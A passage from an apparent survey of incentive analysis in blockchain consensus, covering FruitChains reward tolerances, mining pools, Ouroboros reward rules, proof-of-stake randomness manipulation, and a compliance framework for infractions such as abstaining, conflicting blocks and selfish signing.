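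If ε were additive, measured as a fraction of the total payout, the inequality would be enough for coalitions of every size, and δ could replace 3δ.

### What a smaller δ costs

The segment has to be long for the guarantee to hold, and its length grows in proportion to k/δ. Hoarding shows why. If fruits last for 100 blocks, a coalition can save them up and squeeze 1,100 blocks' worth of its own fruits into a segment of 1,000 blocks. With 35% of the power, it would raise its share of that segment to 37.2%, a gain of about 6%. In a segment of 10,000 blocks, the same trick raises its share to only 35.2%. (The hoarded fruits are missing from the segment before, so over two segments of 1,000 blocks the coalition averages 34.9% and gains nothing. But the theorem has to hold for each segment separately.)

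Dividing δ by ten makes the segment ten times as long. If a week of mining is enough for δ = 10%, then 1% takes ten weeks and 0.1% takes almost two years. Because the protocol spreads the rewards over the segment, miners also wait longer for their full payment.

Luck also affects rewards, even if nobody cheats. Suppose each fruit went to a miner drawn at random in proportion to computing power. By the Chernoff bound, a group that expects m fruits would fall short by a fraction δ or more with probability at most e^(−δ²m/2). To bring this probability down to one in a billion at δ = 10%, the group must expect about 4,100 fruits. For a miner with 1% of the power, this means a segment of about 410,000 fruits. At δ = 1%, the segment needs about 41 million.

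This requirement grows with 1/δ², faster than the length in the theorem. The two are consistent because the theorem keeps δ and the group fixed and requires only that the chance of failure become negligible as k increases. A designer who wants a small δ and a fixed, very low chance of failure has to satisfy the stricter requirement. Making fruits easier to find helps against bad luck, since more are found each week, but not against hoarding, because fruits expire after a certain number of blocks.

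Pass notes that the tolerance δ can be as small as the inverse of a polynomial in k, but that nobody knows how to make it negligible. Segments have length k/δ, so a tolerance of 2⁻ᵏ would require a segment longer than 2ᵏ. In FruitChains, ε is therefore a gain that a miner might actually collect, whereas Dodis and colleagues allowed only a negligible gain.

### When miners see different ledgers

The argument so far has assumed that everybody agrees on who has earned what. But rewards are recorded on a ledger, and miners may have slightly different copies of it at a given moment. Messages can reach different machines in different orders, and a deviating coalition can send a block to some miners and not to others. Suppose two blocks compete for the last place on the chain, and one of them contains 50 of the coalition's fruits. A miner who received that block first may credit the coalition with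 5,050 fruits, while a miner who received the other first may credit it with 5,000. The coalition's utility therefore depends on whose copy of the ledger is used to calculate it.

*Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* answers by taking the comparison least favourable to the protocol. The payoffs are "virtual" because they exist only in the participants' own records. Let Uᵐᵃˣ(deviate) be the coalition's utility according to whichever honest party credits it with the most when it deviates, and Uᵐⁱⁿ(comply) its utility according to whichever credits it with the least when it complies. A protocol is an equilibrium with virtual payoffs against coalitions of up to t parties if

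Uᵐᵃˣ(deviate) ≤ Uᵐⁱⁿ(comply) + ε · |Uᵐⁱⁿ(comply)| + ε′

except with negligible probability, for every such coalition and every efficient strategy. The utility of a coalition is the sum of its members' utilities. A deviation that brings a large gain in the eyes of just one honest miner, with more than negligible probability, is enough to break the equilibrium.

The formula has a multiplicative tolerance, ε, and an additive tolerance, ε′. When utility is the share of rewards, the five steps above fit the formula with ε = 0 and ε′ = δ.

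The inequality must also hold in practically every run, not just on average, so the tolerances have to cover ordinary luck as well as gains from cheating. A coalition that expects to find 10,000 fruits will often find 100 more or fewer, a difference of 1%. If it expects a million, the typical difference is about 1,000, or 0.1%, so longer runs permit a smaller ε.

The FruitChains equilibrium holds against coalitions of up to n − 1 of the n parties when utility is measured by absolute rewards, but only against coalitions of fewer than n/2 when it is measured by relative rewards.

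A coalition with 60% of the power illustrates the difference. Suppose all the miners together find 1,000 fruits an hour, each worth one coin. By complying, the coalition earns 600 coins an hour, or 60% of the total. If it instead used its majority to take over the chain and leave out everyone else's fruits, it would still earn 600 coins an hour, because its machines would find no more fruits than before, but these would now be 100% of the total. The takeover therefore benefits a coalition that cares about its share, but not one that cares only about coins, however large it is. The limit for absolute rewards is n − 1 rather than n because the coalition's rewards must appear in the records of at least one honest party.

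The coalition can thus wipe out everyone else's income at no cost to itself without violating the bound on absolute rewards.

The result also depends on each fruit earning a fixed number of coins. In Pass and Shi's analysis, the total payout is a fixed amount V. A miner's absolute reward is its share multiplied by V, so anything that raises the share also raises the reward. This is why their equilibrium holds only up to half the mining power, even though it concerns absolute rewards.

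### Pools without bad luck

Miners join pools largely because solo mining pays rarely and unpredictably. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of Bitcoin's power would find a block about once every two years. If fruits were 1,000 times as common as blocks, the same miner would find one about every 17 hours. Pass and Shi concluded that FruitChains "significantly lessens (or even obliterates) the need for mining pools", and Stouka and Zacharias list several later papers that accept this reasoning.

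Stouka and Zacharias object that pools also save money. Before a miner can compute a single hash, it has to assemble the puzzle, which involves three tasks in every round:

- finding the longest valid chain
- checking the new fruits and selecting the recent ones that the chain lacks
- checking the new payments

The work each task takes does not depend on how many hashes the miner then computes. Solo miners each have to do this work, while a pool has to do it only once.

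If 1,000 equal miners each earn 10 a round on average, spend 7 on hashing and spend 2 on preparing the puzzle, each keeps 1 when mining solo. If all 1,000 share one preparation, each pays 0.002 for it and keeps almost 3. Even two miners who shared the preparation would each double their profit from 1 to 2, so solo mining in this example is far from an equilibrium against coalitions of two if utility is profit. Pass and Shi's theorem is unaffected, because utility in the theorem is reward and the pool's members earn the same rewards as before.

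Stouka and Zacharias design a pool that includes every miner. In each round, a leader prepares the puzzle and sends it to the members, who all work on it. When a member finds a block, the leader adds up the rewards for the fruits in it, subtracts what it has spent on preparation since the last block, and divides the remainder equally among all members, including itself. With ten members, rewards of 1,000 and costs of 100, the other nine members get 90 each and the leader gets 190, which includes the 100 it spent. If the costs exceed the rewards, the leader keeps all the rewards.

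The members don't have to trust the leader about money, because they know what its work should cost and checking a payment takes much less effort than preparing a puzzle. Everyone also watches for blocks and fruits from a different puzzle, which would mean that a member is mining for itself. If one appears, the pool dissolves and all the miners go back to working alone. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs*, an earlier analysis of Bitcoin, assumed that the leader could identify and expel the cheat. Stouka and Zacharias avoid this assumption because a cheat can mine under a name that the leader doesn't know.

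Stouka and Zacharias prove that joining this pool and obeying its rules is an equilibrium with virtual payoffs. Steadier rewards do not prevent it, because the savings from sharing costs are the same whether income is steady or not. The proof does not show that miners would reach this equilibrium. A miner cannot start sharing costs unless others agree, but the others would have the same motive, and pools are already familiar. Stouka and Zacharias observe that four pools control most of Bitcoin's computing power.

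The motive to join a pool is stronger when the preparation costs more relative to a miner's revenue. Spending a dollar a day to check the ledger hardly matters to a company that earns $10,000 a day from mining, but it takes half the revenue of someone who earns $2 a day. Small miners, whose independence FruitChains was supposed to protect, therefore have the most to gain from a pool.

Equal payments also tempt members to stop mining. In the example with 1,000 miners, a member who secretly switched off its machines would save 7 a round, while its share of the pool's income would fall by only 0.01. Either the tolerance has to be large enough to cover this saving, or the pool has to measure each member's work. Bitcoin pools measure work by counting solutions to easier puzzles, and fruits could serve the same purpose.

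In the single pool, the leader alone decides which chain is the ledger and which payments go into it. The members' utility is profit, so this loss of independence does not affect whether the equilibrium condition holds. But the fairness theorem requires that no attacker control half the computing power, and in the pool the leader chooses the puzzles that all of it works on.

A malicious member can also destroy the pool by publishing just one fruit from a puzzle of its own, because the rules then oblige everyone to leave. The others would save more by ignoring the fruit and staying together, so the threat to dissolve the pool may be as empty as the threats that Gradwohl and colleagues wanted to exclude. But if the members did ignore it, each of them could start mining for itself while staying in the pool.

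## Ouroboros: deriving an equilibrium from a cryptographic proof

Proof of stake uses a random draw to choose who adds the next block, rather than a computing race to solve a puzzle. Each participant's chance of winning is proportional to its stake, the number of coins it holds. In *Ouroboros*, Kiayias, Russell and colleagues (2017) presented what they believed to be the first such ledger with a rigorous security proof. They borrowed the idea behind FruitChains' rewards and used the security proof to show that honest play is an approximate equilibrium with a far smaller epsilon.

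### Slots, leaders and endorsers

Ouroboros divides time into slots, each long enough for a message to reach everyone, and groups the slots into epochs. The draw assigns each slot to one coin holder, the slot leader, and only that leader may sign a block for it. Someone with 20% of the coins leads each slot with probability 20%. As in Bitcoin, honest leaders extend the longest chain they know and publish their block at once, but signing a block takes almost no computation.

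The draw needs random numbers that nobody can influence. *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake* (2022) describes what goes wrong if the hash of the last block picks the next leader. The last leader can try many versions of its block until one of them makes it leader again, which is a grinding attack. In Ouroboros, the slot leaders of one epoch instead toss coins together for the next. If an epoch has 10k slots, they proceed as follows:

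1. In the first 4k slots, each leader publishes a random string in sealed form, so that it can't change the string later. It also sends the others encrypted shares of the string.
2. In the next 4k slots, the leaders open their strings.
3. In the last 2k slots, if somebody has refused to open a string, the others combine their shares and recover it.

The sum of the strings determines the next epoch's draw. Withholding the last message, which was a problem in secret sharing, achieves nothing here as long as most of the group is honest.

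The draw also assigns an input endorser to each slot. The endorser checks new payments and signs a batch of them, and leaders copy these endorsements into their blocks. A leader may include an endorsement up to 2k slots late, so an endorsement, like a fruit, can go into a later block if the first one is lost. But the draw limits how many endorsements each holder can issue per epoch, whereas the number of fruits a miner finds depends on luck.

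### What the security proof guarantees

Kiayias and colleagues prove persistence and liveness. An honest party reports a payment as stable once it is more than k blocks deep. Persistence means that after one honest party does so, no honest party will ever report a conflicting payment as stable. Liveness means that if all honest parties try to include a payment, it becomes stable within 2k slots.

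Both hold against an attacker that may do anything, if its stake is below (1 − m)/2 − σ, where m is a safety margin and σ is the largest shift in the ownership of coins over one epoch. With m = 10% and σ = 2%, the limit is 43%. The proof also assumes that messages arrive within their slot, that honest parties are never offline for more than k slots, and that an attacker needs some time to take over a party it has targeted.

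The probability that the guarantees fail is at most the number of epochs times the sum of four error terms. These cover the chance that honest parties disagree about blocks more than k deep, that the chain grows too slowly, that a long stretch of it contains too few honest blocks, and that the coin tossing falls short of a perfect random source. A larger k makes the errors smaller. Cardano uses a later version, Ouroboros Praos. According to Intersect's *cardano praos basics*, there is only a "vanishingly small" probability that honest parties in Praos disagree about blocks older than the latest 2,160, or that any 12-hour stretch of the chain contains no honest block.

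Neither persistence nor liveness ensures that everyone gets a fair share of the blocks. The worst case is the same as in Bitcoin. A coalition with 40% of the stake that leads 400 of an epoch's 1,000 slots can displace 400 of the 600 honest blocks. It then has two thirds of the chain, although both properties still hold.

### Paying for the draw instead of the block

The reward rule prevents the coalition from profiting from this. The protocol collects an epoch's transaction fees in a pool P. If a holder led Lᵢ of the epoch's R slots and signed Eᵢ of the r endorsements on the ledger, it can claim

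(β · Eᵢ/r + (1 − β) · Lᵢ/R) · P,

where the designer chooses β between 0 and 1. The number Lᵢ counts every slot that the draw gave the holder, whether or not it issued a block. (The paper later repeats the formula with r and R swapped. This must be a slip, because that version would pay out more than the whole pool whenever some endorsements were missing.)

If β is one half and the pool contains 500 coins, the coalition with 400 of the 1,000 slots and 400 of the 1,000 endorsements receives 200 coins. Displacing 400 honest blocks does not change its leader reward, because the draw has already fixed it. Its endorsement reward stays the same because the 200 surviving honest blocks can record all the honest endorsements. If the leaders' half of the pool were instead paid per block on the chain, the coalition would get two thirds of that half, and its income would rise from 200 to about 267 coins.

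Kiayias and colleagues explain that they pay leaders who issue no blocks because, if pay depended on blocks, a coalition could raise its share by withholding them, as a selfish miner does, and the equilibrium theorem would no longer hold. They pay a flat amount per endorsement for a similar reason. If the first endorser to process a payment earned the fee, a coalition could use its blocks to push honest endorsements off the chain and then endorse the same payments itself.

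### From a failure probability to epsilon

The paper's Theorem 7.1 states that, for any fixed ε > 0, the honest profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium against every coalition below the stake limit. It requires the total rewards to grow no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter, and the failure probability to be negligible. For simplicity, Kiayias and colleagues assume that stakes stay constant and that running the protocol costs practically nothing. The proof is short:

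1. A coalition deviates in any way it likes while everyone else complies. The security proof already covers this situation, because it allows for any behaviour by a minority.
2. With probability at least 1 − p, the ledger works as promised. All honest endorsements get onto it, so the coalition receives at most its entitlement, the amount the formula would give it if all its members did their jobs.
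3. With probability at most p, security fails. In the worst case, the coalition then takes all the rewards the system ever pays, M.
4. The coalition's expected payoff is therefore at most its expected entitlement plus p · M. It could have had the entitlement by complying, so deviating gains it at most p · M.

If p is 2⁻⁴⁰ and the system pays out a billion coins over its lifetime, ε is about 0.0009 coins. Kiayias and colleagues use the same probability as a benchmark when they calculate how large the coin-tossing group must be to keep an honest majority through 32,768 daily epochs, or about 90 years. If p were one in a thousand, ε would be a million coins. Doubling the system's lifetime also quadruples ε, because the bound on p doubles and, at a constant rate of pay, so does the total payout M.

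Unlike the tolerance in FruitChains, this ε does not have to cover ordinary luck. A holder with 20% of the coins may lead 18% or 22% of an epoch's slots, but a coalition cannot change the draw, and luck affects honest and dishonest holders equally, so it does not affect the comparison. The bound is therefore useful even for small holders. Someone with a millionth of the stake can expect 1,000 of the billion coins, and 0.0009 coins is less than a millionth of that.

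M includes only what the protocol itself pays, so the calculation does not cover gains from outside, such as bribes.

### When security implies equilibrium

The step from security to equilibrium follows the general bound in *Colordag*, which requires that payoffs be capped and that no deviation be profitable while security holds. The second condition is harder to meet. Bitcoin also provides persistence and liveness when most of the computing power is honest, yet a miner with 35% of the power can profit by withholding blocks (selfish mining). Ferreira, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* that selfish mining does not violate consensus. It changes whose blocks survive, which affects rewards but is not determined by Bitcoin's security guarantees.

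The converse fails. Suppose a ledger pays every holder in proportion to its coins, regardless of what anyone does. No deviation can change anybody's pay, so the honest profile is an exact equilibrium (ε = 0). But so is every other profile, including the one in which nobody issues a block and the ledger never records a payment. A single malicious holder could also do whatever damage the protocol's design allows without reducing its own pay.

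Ouroboros' leader rewards are close to such a salary. If the leaders in the 40% coalition issue no blocks, the coalition still receives its 200 coins, though it loses the 100 coins for endorsements if its endorsers also do nothing. Meanwhile, the chain grows at 60% of its normal speed, and payments take two thirds longer to become k blocks deep. Complying and doing nothing are therefore both best responses for a leader, so the equilibrium is not strict. If issuing blocks cost even a little, abstaining would be better.

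Kiayias and colleagues say that the proof could be extended to include costs, because the protocol could pay for each endorsement and each coin-tossing message. An attacker can't keep these off the ledger, so whoever did the work gets paid. This doesn't work for blocks, because a leader can follow the protocol and still lose its block to a longer branch, so a reward for surviving blocks would again make withholding profitable.

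### Paying per block with perfect randomness

In *Proof-of-Stake Mining Games with Perfect Randomness*, Ferreira and Weinberg (2021) studied how large a coalition could be if a proof-of-stake ledger did pay for surviving blocks. Their ledger follows the longest chain, and its random draw comes from a perfect outside source. A holder's utility is its share of the blocks on the chain. They assume that a holder loses ties and that fines deter anyone from publishing two blocks for the same slot.

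They proved that honest play is an equilibrium if nobody has more than 30.8% of the stake, but not if somebody has more than about 32.5%. (The conference version by Ferreira and Weinberg gave the upper figure as 32.8%.) The threshold for Bitcoin is about 32.9%, so proof of stake does slightly worse even with perfect randomness.

The reason is that a leader does not have to decide which block its own will follow until it publishes. Suppose a dishonest holder leads slot 1 and keeps its block secret, and honest leaders then publish blocks 2 and 3. A selfish miner in Bitcoin would give up on block 1. The dishonest holder waits, and then gets slot 4:

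- If it also leads slot 5, it publishes 1, 4 and 5 as a branch of three blocks, which displaces blocks 2 and 3.
- If an honest leader gets slot 5, the holder gives up on block 1 but keeps block 4 secret. If it leads slot 6, it attaches 4 and 6 to block 3 and displaces block 5.

A Bitcoin miner would have had to choose between these two places for block 4 before starting to look for it, because the proof of work covers the reference to the previous block. For a holder with a fraction α of the stake, this strategy yields a share of

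(4α² − 8α³ − α⁴ + 7α⁵ − 3α⁶) / (1 − α − 2α² + 3α⁴ − 3α⁵ + α⁶).

With exactly a third of the stake, the holder gets 34.1% of the blocks, compared with 33.7% for the best strategy in Bitcoin. With 35% of the stake, it gets 37.4%, so ε, measured as a share of the blocks, must be at least 0.024.

Withholding never increases the number of blocks the holder gets per day, because slots pass at a fixed rate and there is no difficulty to adjust. Ferreira and Weinberg still consider the holder's share of blocks the right measure in the long run, because rewards are paid in coins, and a holder leads more slots as its share of the coins grows. In their simulations, a holder that started above the threshold kept increasing its share.

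Perfect outside randomness is a strong assumption. Ferreira and Weinberg cite an earlier result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues for longest-chain ledgers that take their randomness from the chain itself. In that model, holders of every size can profit by deviating, because they can partly predict future draws.

| Source of randomness | What earns rewards | Largest stake for which honest play is an equilibrium |
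|---|---|---|
| The chain itself | surviving blocks | none |
| Perfect outside source | surviving blocks | between 30.8% and 32.5% |
| Joint coin tossing (Ouroboros) | slots drawn and endorsements | just under half, with a negligible ε |

### When silence changes the next draw

Theorem 7.1 depends on the coalition having no influence over the draw. The coin tossing that ensures this can require many messages, and several later systems use methods that need fewer messages but leave leaders some influence.

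Ethereum, a large proof-of-stake ledger, divides time into epochs of 32 slots and maintains a running random number called RANDAO. Each block mixes its leader's signature into the number. A leader cannot choose its signature, but it can withhold the block, which leaves the number unchanged. A party that leads the last k slots of an epoch can therefore compute 2ᵏ possible schedules for a future epoch, or four if k is 2, and pick the best. Skipping one block is worthwhile if it brings at least two extra slots.

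Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the best strategy of this kind. A holder with 5% of the stake can get 5.048% of the slots, one with 10% can get 10.19%, and one with 20% can get 20.68%. For the 20% holder, honest play is an approximate equilibrium only if ε, measured as a share of the slots, is at least 0.0068, or 3.4% of the holder's honest income. The incentive to manipulate grows if a run of consecutive blocks is worth more than the same blocks separately. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, modeled a hypothetical bonus of ten block rewards for any run of five or more blocks, which raised the gain for a 20% holder to 4.8%.

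Their remedy is the opposite of Ouroboros' rule. They would fine leaders who miss slots near the end of an epoch, with higher fines for later slots and for several misses together, and they calculated the fines needed to make honest play ε-optimal for holders with 5% to 10% of the stake. Ouroboros can pay silent leaders because the others can recover a missing string. In Ethereum, a leader's silence affects a future draw, so paying silent leaders would make manipulation cheaper.

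In the original design of Algorand, another proof-of-stake ledger, each coin receives a random-looking number in every round, and the owner of the coin with the lowest number leads. The winning number also determines the numbers for the next round, so an owner with several low numbers can reveal whichever gives them the best prospects. Holders of any size can gain a little from this. Ferreira and colleagues calculated that someone with 10% of the coins can lead at most 10.15% of the rounds, even if they see everybody else's numbers first. *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024) proves that an observer could detect any profitable manipulation from the sequence of winning numbers.

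Manipulation is hard to punish even when it is detected, because one person can hold many accounts. *Your Loss is My Gain* (2026) considers a rule that lowers an account's chance of election after that account manipulates the draw. If other accounts receive the lost probability, some of them may belong to the same person, and if no account receives it, some slots will have no leader.

Cardano faces this problem too, because Praos replaced the joint coin tossing with random values that leaders put into their blocks. Cardano's problem statement *CPS 0021* acknowledges that attackers can influence the election of leaders by grinding. According to Cardano's explanatory page *grinding attack*, this becomes feasible with roughly 20% of the stake. Cardano's *CIP 0161* proposes a change called Phalanx, which would make grinding require about 10¹⁰ times as much computation but would not rule it out.

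The proof of Theorem 7.1 does not apply to such a system, because a coalition's expected entitlement now depends on its strategy. If grinding raised a coalition's share of a billion coins from 20% to 20.1%, it would gain a million coins, about a billion times the 0.0009 in the earlier example.

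## Proof-of-stake rewards and costs: which deviations follow when equilibrium fails

When the honest profile is not an ε-Nash equilibrium, some party can gain more than ε by deviating, but we can't infer from this what that party will do. A slot leader that switches off its machine slows the ledger down, while one that signs two conflicting blocks may leave users with different versions of the ledger, which a designer may fear much more. Karakostas and colleagues developed a way to determine which kinds of deviation self-interest can lead to.

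### Infractions and reachable profiles

An infraction is a named kind of deviation. Formally, it is a test X that takes a record of a run and a party, and gives 1 if the party misbehaved in the specified way and 0 if it did not. An honest party must always score 0, but a party that scores 0 may still have deviated in some other way. Karakostas and colleagues mainly study two infractions:

- **Conflicting blocks:** a party produces two different valid blocks for the same position in the chain.
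- **Abstaining:** a party skips a slot in which it should have taken part.

The analysis starts from the honest profile. In each step, one party changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. The new strategy must be a best response, meaning that no other strategy would give the party more utility, and it must raise that utility by more than ε. Another party may then take a step from the new profile, and so on. The protocol's "cone" consists of the honest profile and every profile that such steps can reach. The protocol is compliant with respect to X if no party in any of these profiles runs a program that could commit X.

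Suppose ε is 1 and party A's best deviation is to publish its blocks late, which gains it 2. Once A does so, party B's best response is to sign conflicting blocks, which gains B 3. The protocol is therefore not compliant with respect to conflicting blocks, even though no party would sign them if all the others were honest.

### Equilibrium as compliance with everything

Theorem 1 of the paper states that a protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium exactly when it is compliant with respect to every possible infraction. The proof has two halves:

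1. Suppose the honest profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium. No party can gain more than ε by changing its strategy, so nobody can take even one step, and the cone contains only the honest profile. Honest parties never commit an infraction, so the protocol is compliant whatever X is.
2. Suppose the protocol is compliant with respect to every X. One possible X is "runs any program other than the honest one", so the cone can contain only the honest profile. If some party could gain more than ε by deviating, its best response would lead to another profile in the cone. Therefore no party can, and the honest profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

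The second half assumes that a best response exists. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* showed that some games have none, because every program can be replaced by a slightly better one. In such a game nobody could take a step, so a protocol with very profitable deviations would pass as compliant. A ledger can avoid this problem by setting a fixed limit on how many blocks a party can sign in each slot.

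Compliance with respect to one infraction is a weaker property than equilibrium. For example, every protocol is compliant with respect to a test that always returns 0 (no infraction). But compliance may still hold when equilibrium fails, and a designer can then concentrate on the remaining deviations. Showing that a protocol is not compliant is also useful, because it identifies the behaviour that needs a penalty.

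A protocol can be compliant even when an infraction is profitable, because only best responses count as steps. If a party could gain 5 by withholding blocks and 4 by signing conflicting ones, only withholding would count as a step. A party that never thought of withholding might well sign conflicting blocks.

### Paying holders for their stake

Suppose a ledger divides a fixed sum among coin holders in proportion to their stake, provided that at least one block appears, much as Ouroboros does with its leader rewards. If taking part costs nothing, a party can gain almost nothing by deviating. Let α be the probability that no block appears when everybody complies. An honest party expects 1 − α times its reward, and a deviator can get at most the whole reward, so the honest profile is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε equal to α times the largest reward. If the largest holder is due 200 coins and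 α is one in a million, ε is 0.0002 coins.

Costs change the result by making it profitable to abstain. Suppose that 100 parties each hold 1% of the stake and are due 10 coins, and that running a node costs each party 1 coin. A party that takes part keeps 9 coins, while one that abstains keeps all 10, because the other 99 will almost certainly produce a block without it. No deviation can bring in more than 10 coins, so the honest profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium. If ε is 0.5, though, any party can deviate by abstaining, because the 1-coin gain exceeds ε.

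Each time a party leaves, the next faces nearly the same choice. Karakostas and colleagues warn that in the extreme case everybody abstains and the ledger stops. If the parties leave one at a time, this reward rule should prevent that, because the last active party would lose its own 10 coins by leaving. But that party needs to produce only one block to collect them. If the parties decide at the same time, each expecting the others to stay, they may all leave.

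The ledger becomes insecure long before that. Suppose an attacker owns ten of the 100 shares and stays active. It has 10% of the active stake while everyone takes part, but once 81 of the other 90 parties have left, it has ten of the 19 active shares, which is a majority. Those 81 parties have saved 81 coins in total, compared with a total payout of 1,000, and none of them gained more than 1. The bound of 1 is therefore reassuring only if parties ignore a gain of that size, which here is 11% of their profit.

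Large holders can abstain almost as safely as small ones under this rule if each slot has one randomly drawn leader and everyone else complies. The ledger then produces no blocks only if the absent holder is drawn to lead every slot. For a holder with 40% of the stake, the probability of this over 100 slots is about 10⁻⁴⁰.

Large holders gain proportionally less by abstaining, because running a proof-of-stake node, like preparing a puzzle in FruitChains, costs about the same for everyone. Karakostas and colleagues estimated that a production-grade Cardano node cost about $180 a month in January 2022. Abstaining would raise the monthly profit of a holder due $200 in rewards from $20 to $200, but would raise the profit of a holder due $20,000 by less than 1%.

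Proof of work does not have this weakness. The ledger records how many coins people own, but it can measure computing power only through the work that miners do. A miner on FruitChains who switches off their machines finds no fruits and earns nothing.

In early 2022, Algorand rewarded stake alone. Holders received 0.00012 Algos a week for each Algo they owned, whether or not they ran a node. Karakostas and colleagues expected small holders not to run nodes, but did not measure how many abstained.

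The same kind of ledger does not encourage conflicting blocks. Karakostas and colleagues proved that a simple protocol with one leader per slot, in which nobody has half the stake, is compliant with respect to conflicting blocks for every ε. A program that signs two blocks for a slot does worse than an otherwise identical program that signs one, because the second signature costs a little and earns nothing.

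The proof must also cover programs that react to other parties, for example by signing two blocks if somebody else has done so. The value of signing two blocks, or of not doing so, does not depend on whether others have signed conflicting blocks, so a party does at least as well by always choosing the better option.

This result partly answers the "nothing-at-stake" objection, which holds that proof-of-stake leaders will sign blocks on every branch because signatures cost almost nothing. On this ledger, the danger is instead that nodes stop sending messages. But only the tiny cost of a second signature discourages nodes from producing one, so even a small outside reward for doing so would reverse the result.

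### Paying per block

If only blocks earn rewards, a leader that skips a slot loses the reward R and saves only the cost C of signing. Abstaining is then no longer profitable when R exceeds C, but other deviations may be. The table shows the results of Karakostas and colleagues for proof-of-stake ledgers where every holder has less than half the stake.

| Ledger | Network | What a party values | Result |
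|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin with fixed difficulty | reliable | rewards | approximate equilibrium |
| Proof of stake, one leader per slot | reliable | rewards or profit | equilibrium with negligible ε |
| Proof of stake, one leader per slot | loses messages | rewards or profit | conflicting blocks pay |
| Proof of stake, several leaders per slot | reliable, random order of delivery | rewards or profit | conflicting blocks pay |
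| Proof of stake, one leader per slot, schedule known in advance | reliable | profit as a share of all rewards | selfish signing pays, conflicting blocks do not |

For Bitcoin, the bound is ε = N · R · (qδ)²/2, where N is the number of slots, q is the total number of hashes miners compute per slot, and δ is the probability that a hash produces a block. An honest miner misses a reward only when someone else finds a block in the same slot, so a deviation could avoid only those losses.

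Suppose messages take ten seconds to arrive, so that a slot lasts ten seconds and qδ is 1/60. Over a year, ε is about 438 block rewards. This is 4% of the honest income of a miner with 20% of the computing power, but 83% for a miner with 1%. The formula is looser than it needs to be for small miners, because other miners find a block in the same ten seconds less than one time in 60. No miner could therefore gain more than about 2% of its income by avoiding such collisions.

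Neither infraction covers selfish mining, because a miner that withholds a block neither abstains nor produces conflicting blocks. Abstaining can also be profitable in Bitcoin when the difficulty varies. Karakostas and colleagues cite work by Goren and Spiegelman in which miners take turns shutting down between difficulty adjustments, because the easier puzzles that follow sometimes make up for the lost revenue.

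On a reliable proof-of-stake ledger with one leader per slot, every block reaches everyone before the next slot begins, so all honest blocks stay on the chain. A deviator could get more blocks only by influencing the leader draw, which a minority has a negligible probability of doing.

### Why leaders sign more than one block

The result is different if the network loses each message with probability d. An honest leader then expects (1 − d)R − C per slot. A leader that signs t different blocks earns the reward if at least one of them arrives, so it expects (1 − dᵗ)R − tC. Take d = 10%, R = 100 and C = 1. One block earns 89 on average, two earn 97 and three earn 96.9. Signing two is best and earns 8 more per slot than signing one, or 800 more for a party that leads 100 slots. An additive ε would have to be at least 800 for the honest profile to remain an equilibrium.

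Bitcoin miners can't protect themselves by producing a second block for the same position, because every block requires its own proof of work. A miner does better to use that work to extend the chain.

A proof-of-stake leader may not need different blocks either, since several copies of the same block should protect it just as well, and sending them would not be an infraction. Events on a test version of Cardano in December 2019 suggest why the blocks may differ in practice. The test paid groups of holders, called stake pools, according to how many of their expected blocks they produced, but the network was unstable and the chain forked. According to Karakostas and colleagues, the pools had an incentive to run several copies of their node at once, to lose fewer messages and to extend every branch. The copies did not coordinate, so they signed different blocks even when extending the same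 chain, which produced more forks. The evidence is anecdotal, since the paper cites a Reddit thread and gives no figures on how many pools did this.

Karakostas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Ethereum, where committees of holders vote on blocks and each accepted vote earns a reward. Without penalties, holders would profit from casting conflicting votes on a network that loses messages, but not on a reliable one.

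Ouroboros Praos and similar protocols can draw several leaders for one slot, which makes extra blocks profitable even when every message arrives. Parties usually keep the block that reaches them first. Suppose a leader has a rival in 20% of its slots, messages arrive in random order, and R and C are again 100 and 1. With one block, the leader loses half of these contests and expects 89 per slot. With three blocks, it loses a quarter of them and expects 92. The extra reward from a fourth block only covers its cost. The incentive depends on the order in which messages arrive, so settling these contests by a random number fixed in the draw should remove it.

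### Selfish signing

If leaders know the schedule in advance, a party can also remove blocks that others have already published. Suppose others lead slots 1 and 2, and the party leads slots 3, 4 and 5. A selfish signer builds on the last block before slot 1, whereas an honest leader would build on the block from slot 2. By slot 5, the selfish signer's branch has three blocks and the other has two, so everyone switches to the longer branch and discards the blocks from slots 1 and 2. In general, a party can displace d blocks whenever it leads the next d + 1 slots.

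A selfish miner in Bitcoin risks losing its secret block, but a selfish signer does not, because it knows that nobody else can publish a block before its branch is the longest. Karakostas and colleagues point out that the signer only needs to know which of the next few slots it leads.

The party ends up with the same number of blocks as it would have had honestly, but its share rises because others lose theirs. Karakostas and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the loss by counting only the cases in which the party displaces one, two or three blocks. A party with stake μ displaces at least

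5(1 − μ)μ² + 6(1 − μ)²μ³ + 3(1 − μ)²μ⁴ + 3(1 − μ)³μ⁴

blocks in every seven slots on average. For a party with 20% of the stake this is 0.196 blocks, or 2.8% of the chain. If signing costs practically nothing, its share rises from 20% to 20.6%. A party with 40% of the stake gets at least 44.2%.

Parties of every size can profit, although small ones gain very little. The safe threshold of about 31% that Ferreira and Weinberg proved does not apply here, because their model assumes that holders cannot foresee the draw. A selfish signer never signs two blocks for the same position, so the ledger remains compliant with respect to conflicting blocks, and a penalty for double signing would not affect this attack.

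### Prices and attack profits

So far, utility has consisted of rewards and costs. Karakostas and colleagues also consider the coin's exchange rate and any gain that an infraction brings from elsewhere. An example of such a gain is a double-spend, in which a buyer receives goods or money and then replaces the part of the chain that contains the payment. Let ρ be a party's expected rewards in coins, x the price of a coin if everybody complies, x′ the price after the infraction and b the outside gain. If conflicting blocks do not change the number of coins earned, deviating gains the party

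b − ρ(x − x′).

The infraction is therefore unprofitable only if the attacker's rewards lose enough value to offset b. To see whether they do, Karakostas and colleagues looked at eight double-spending attacks on proof-of-work currencies between 2013 and 2020. They compared each coin's price five days after the attack with what it would have been had it moved in line with Bitcoin.

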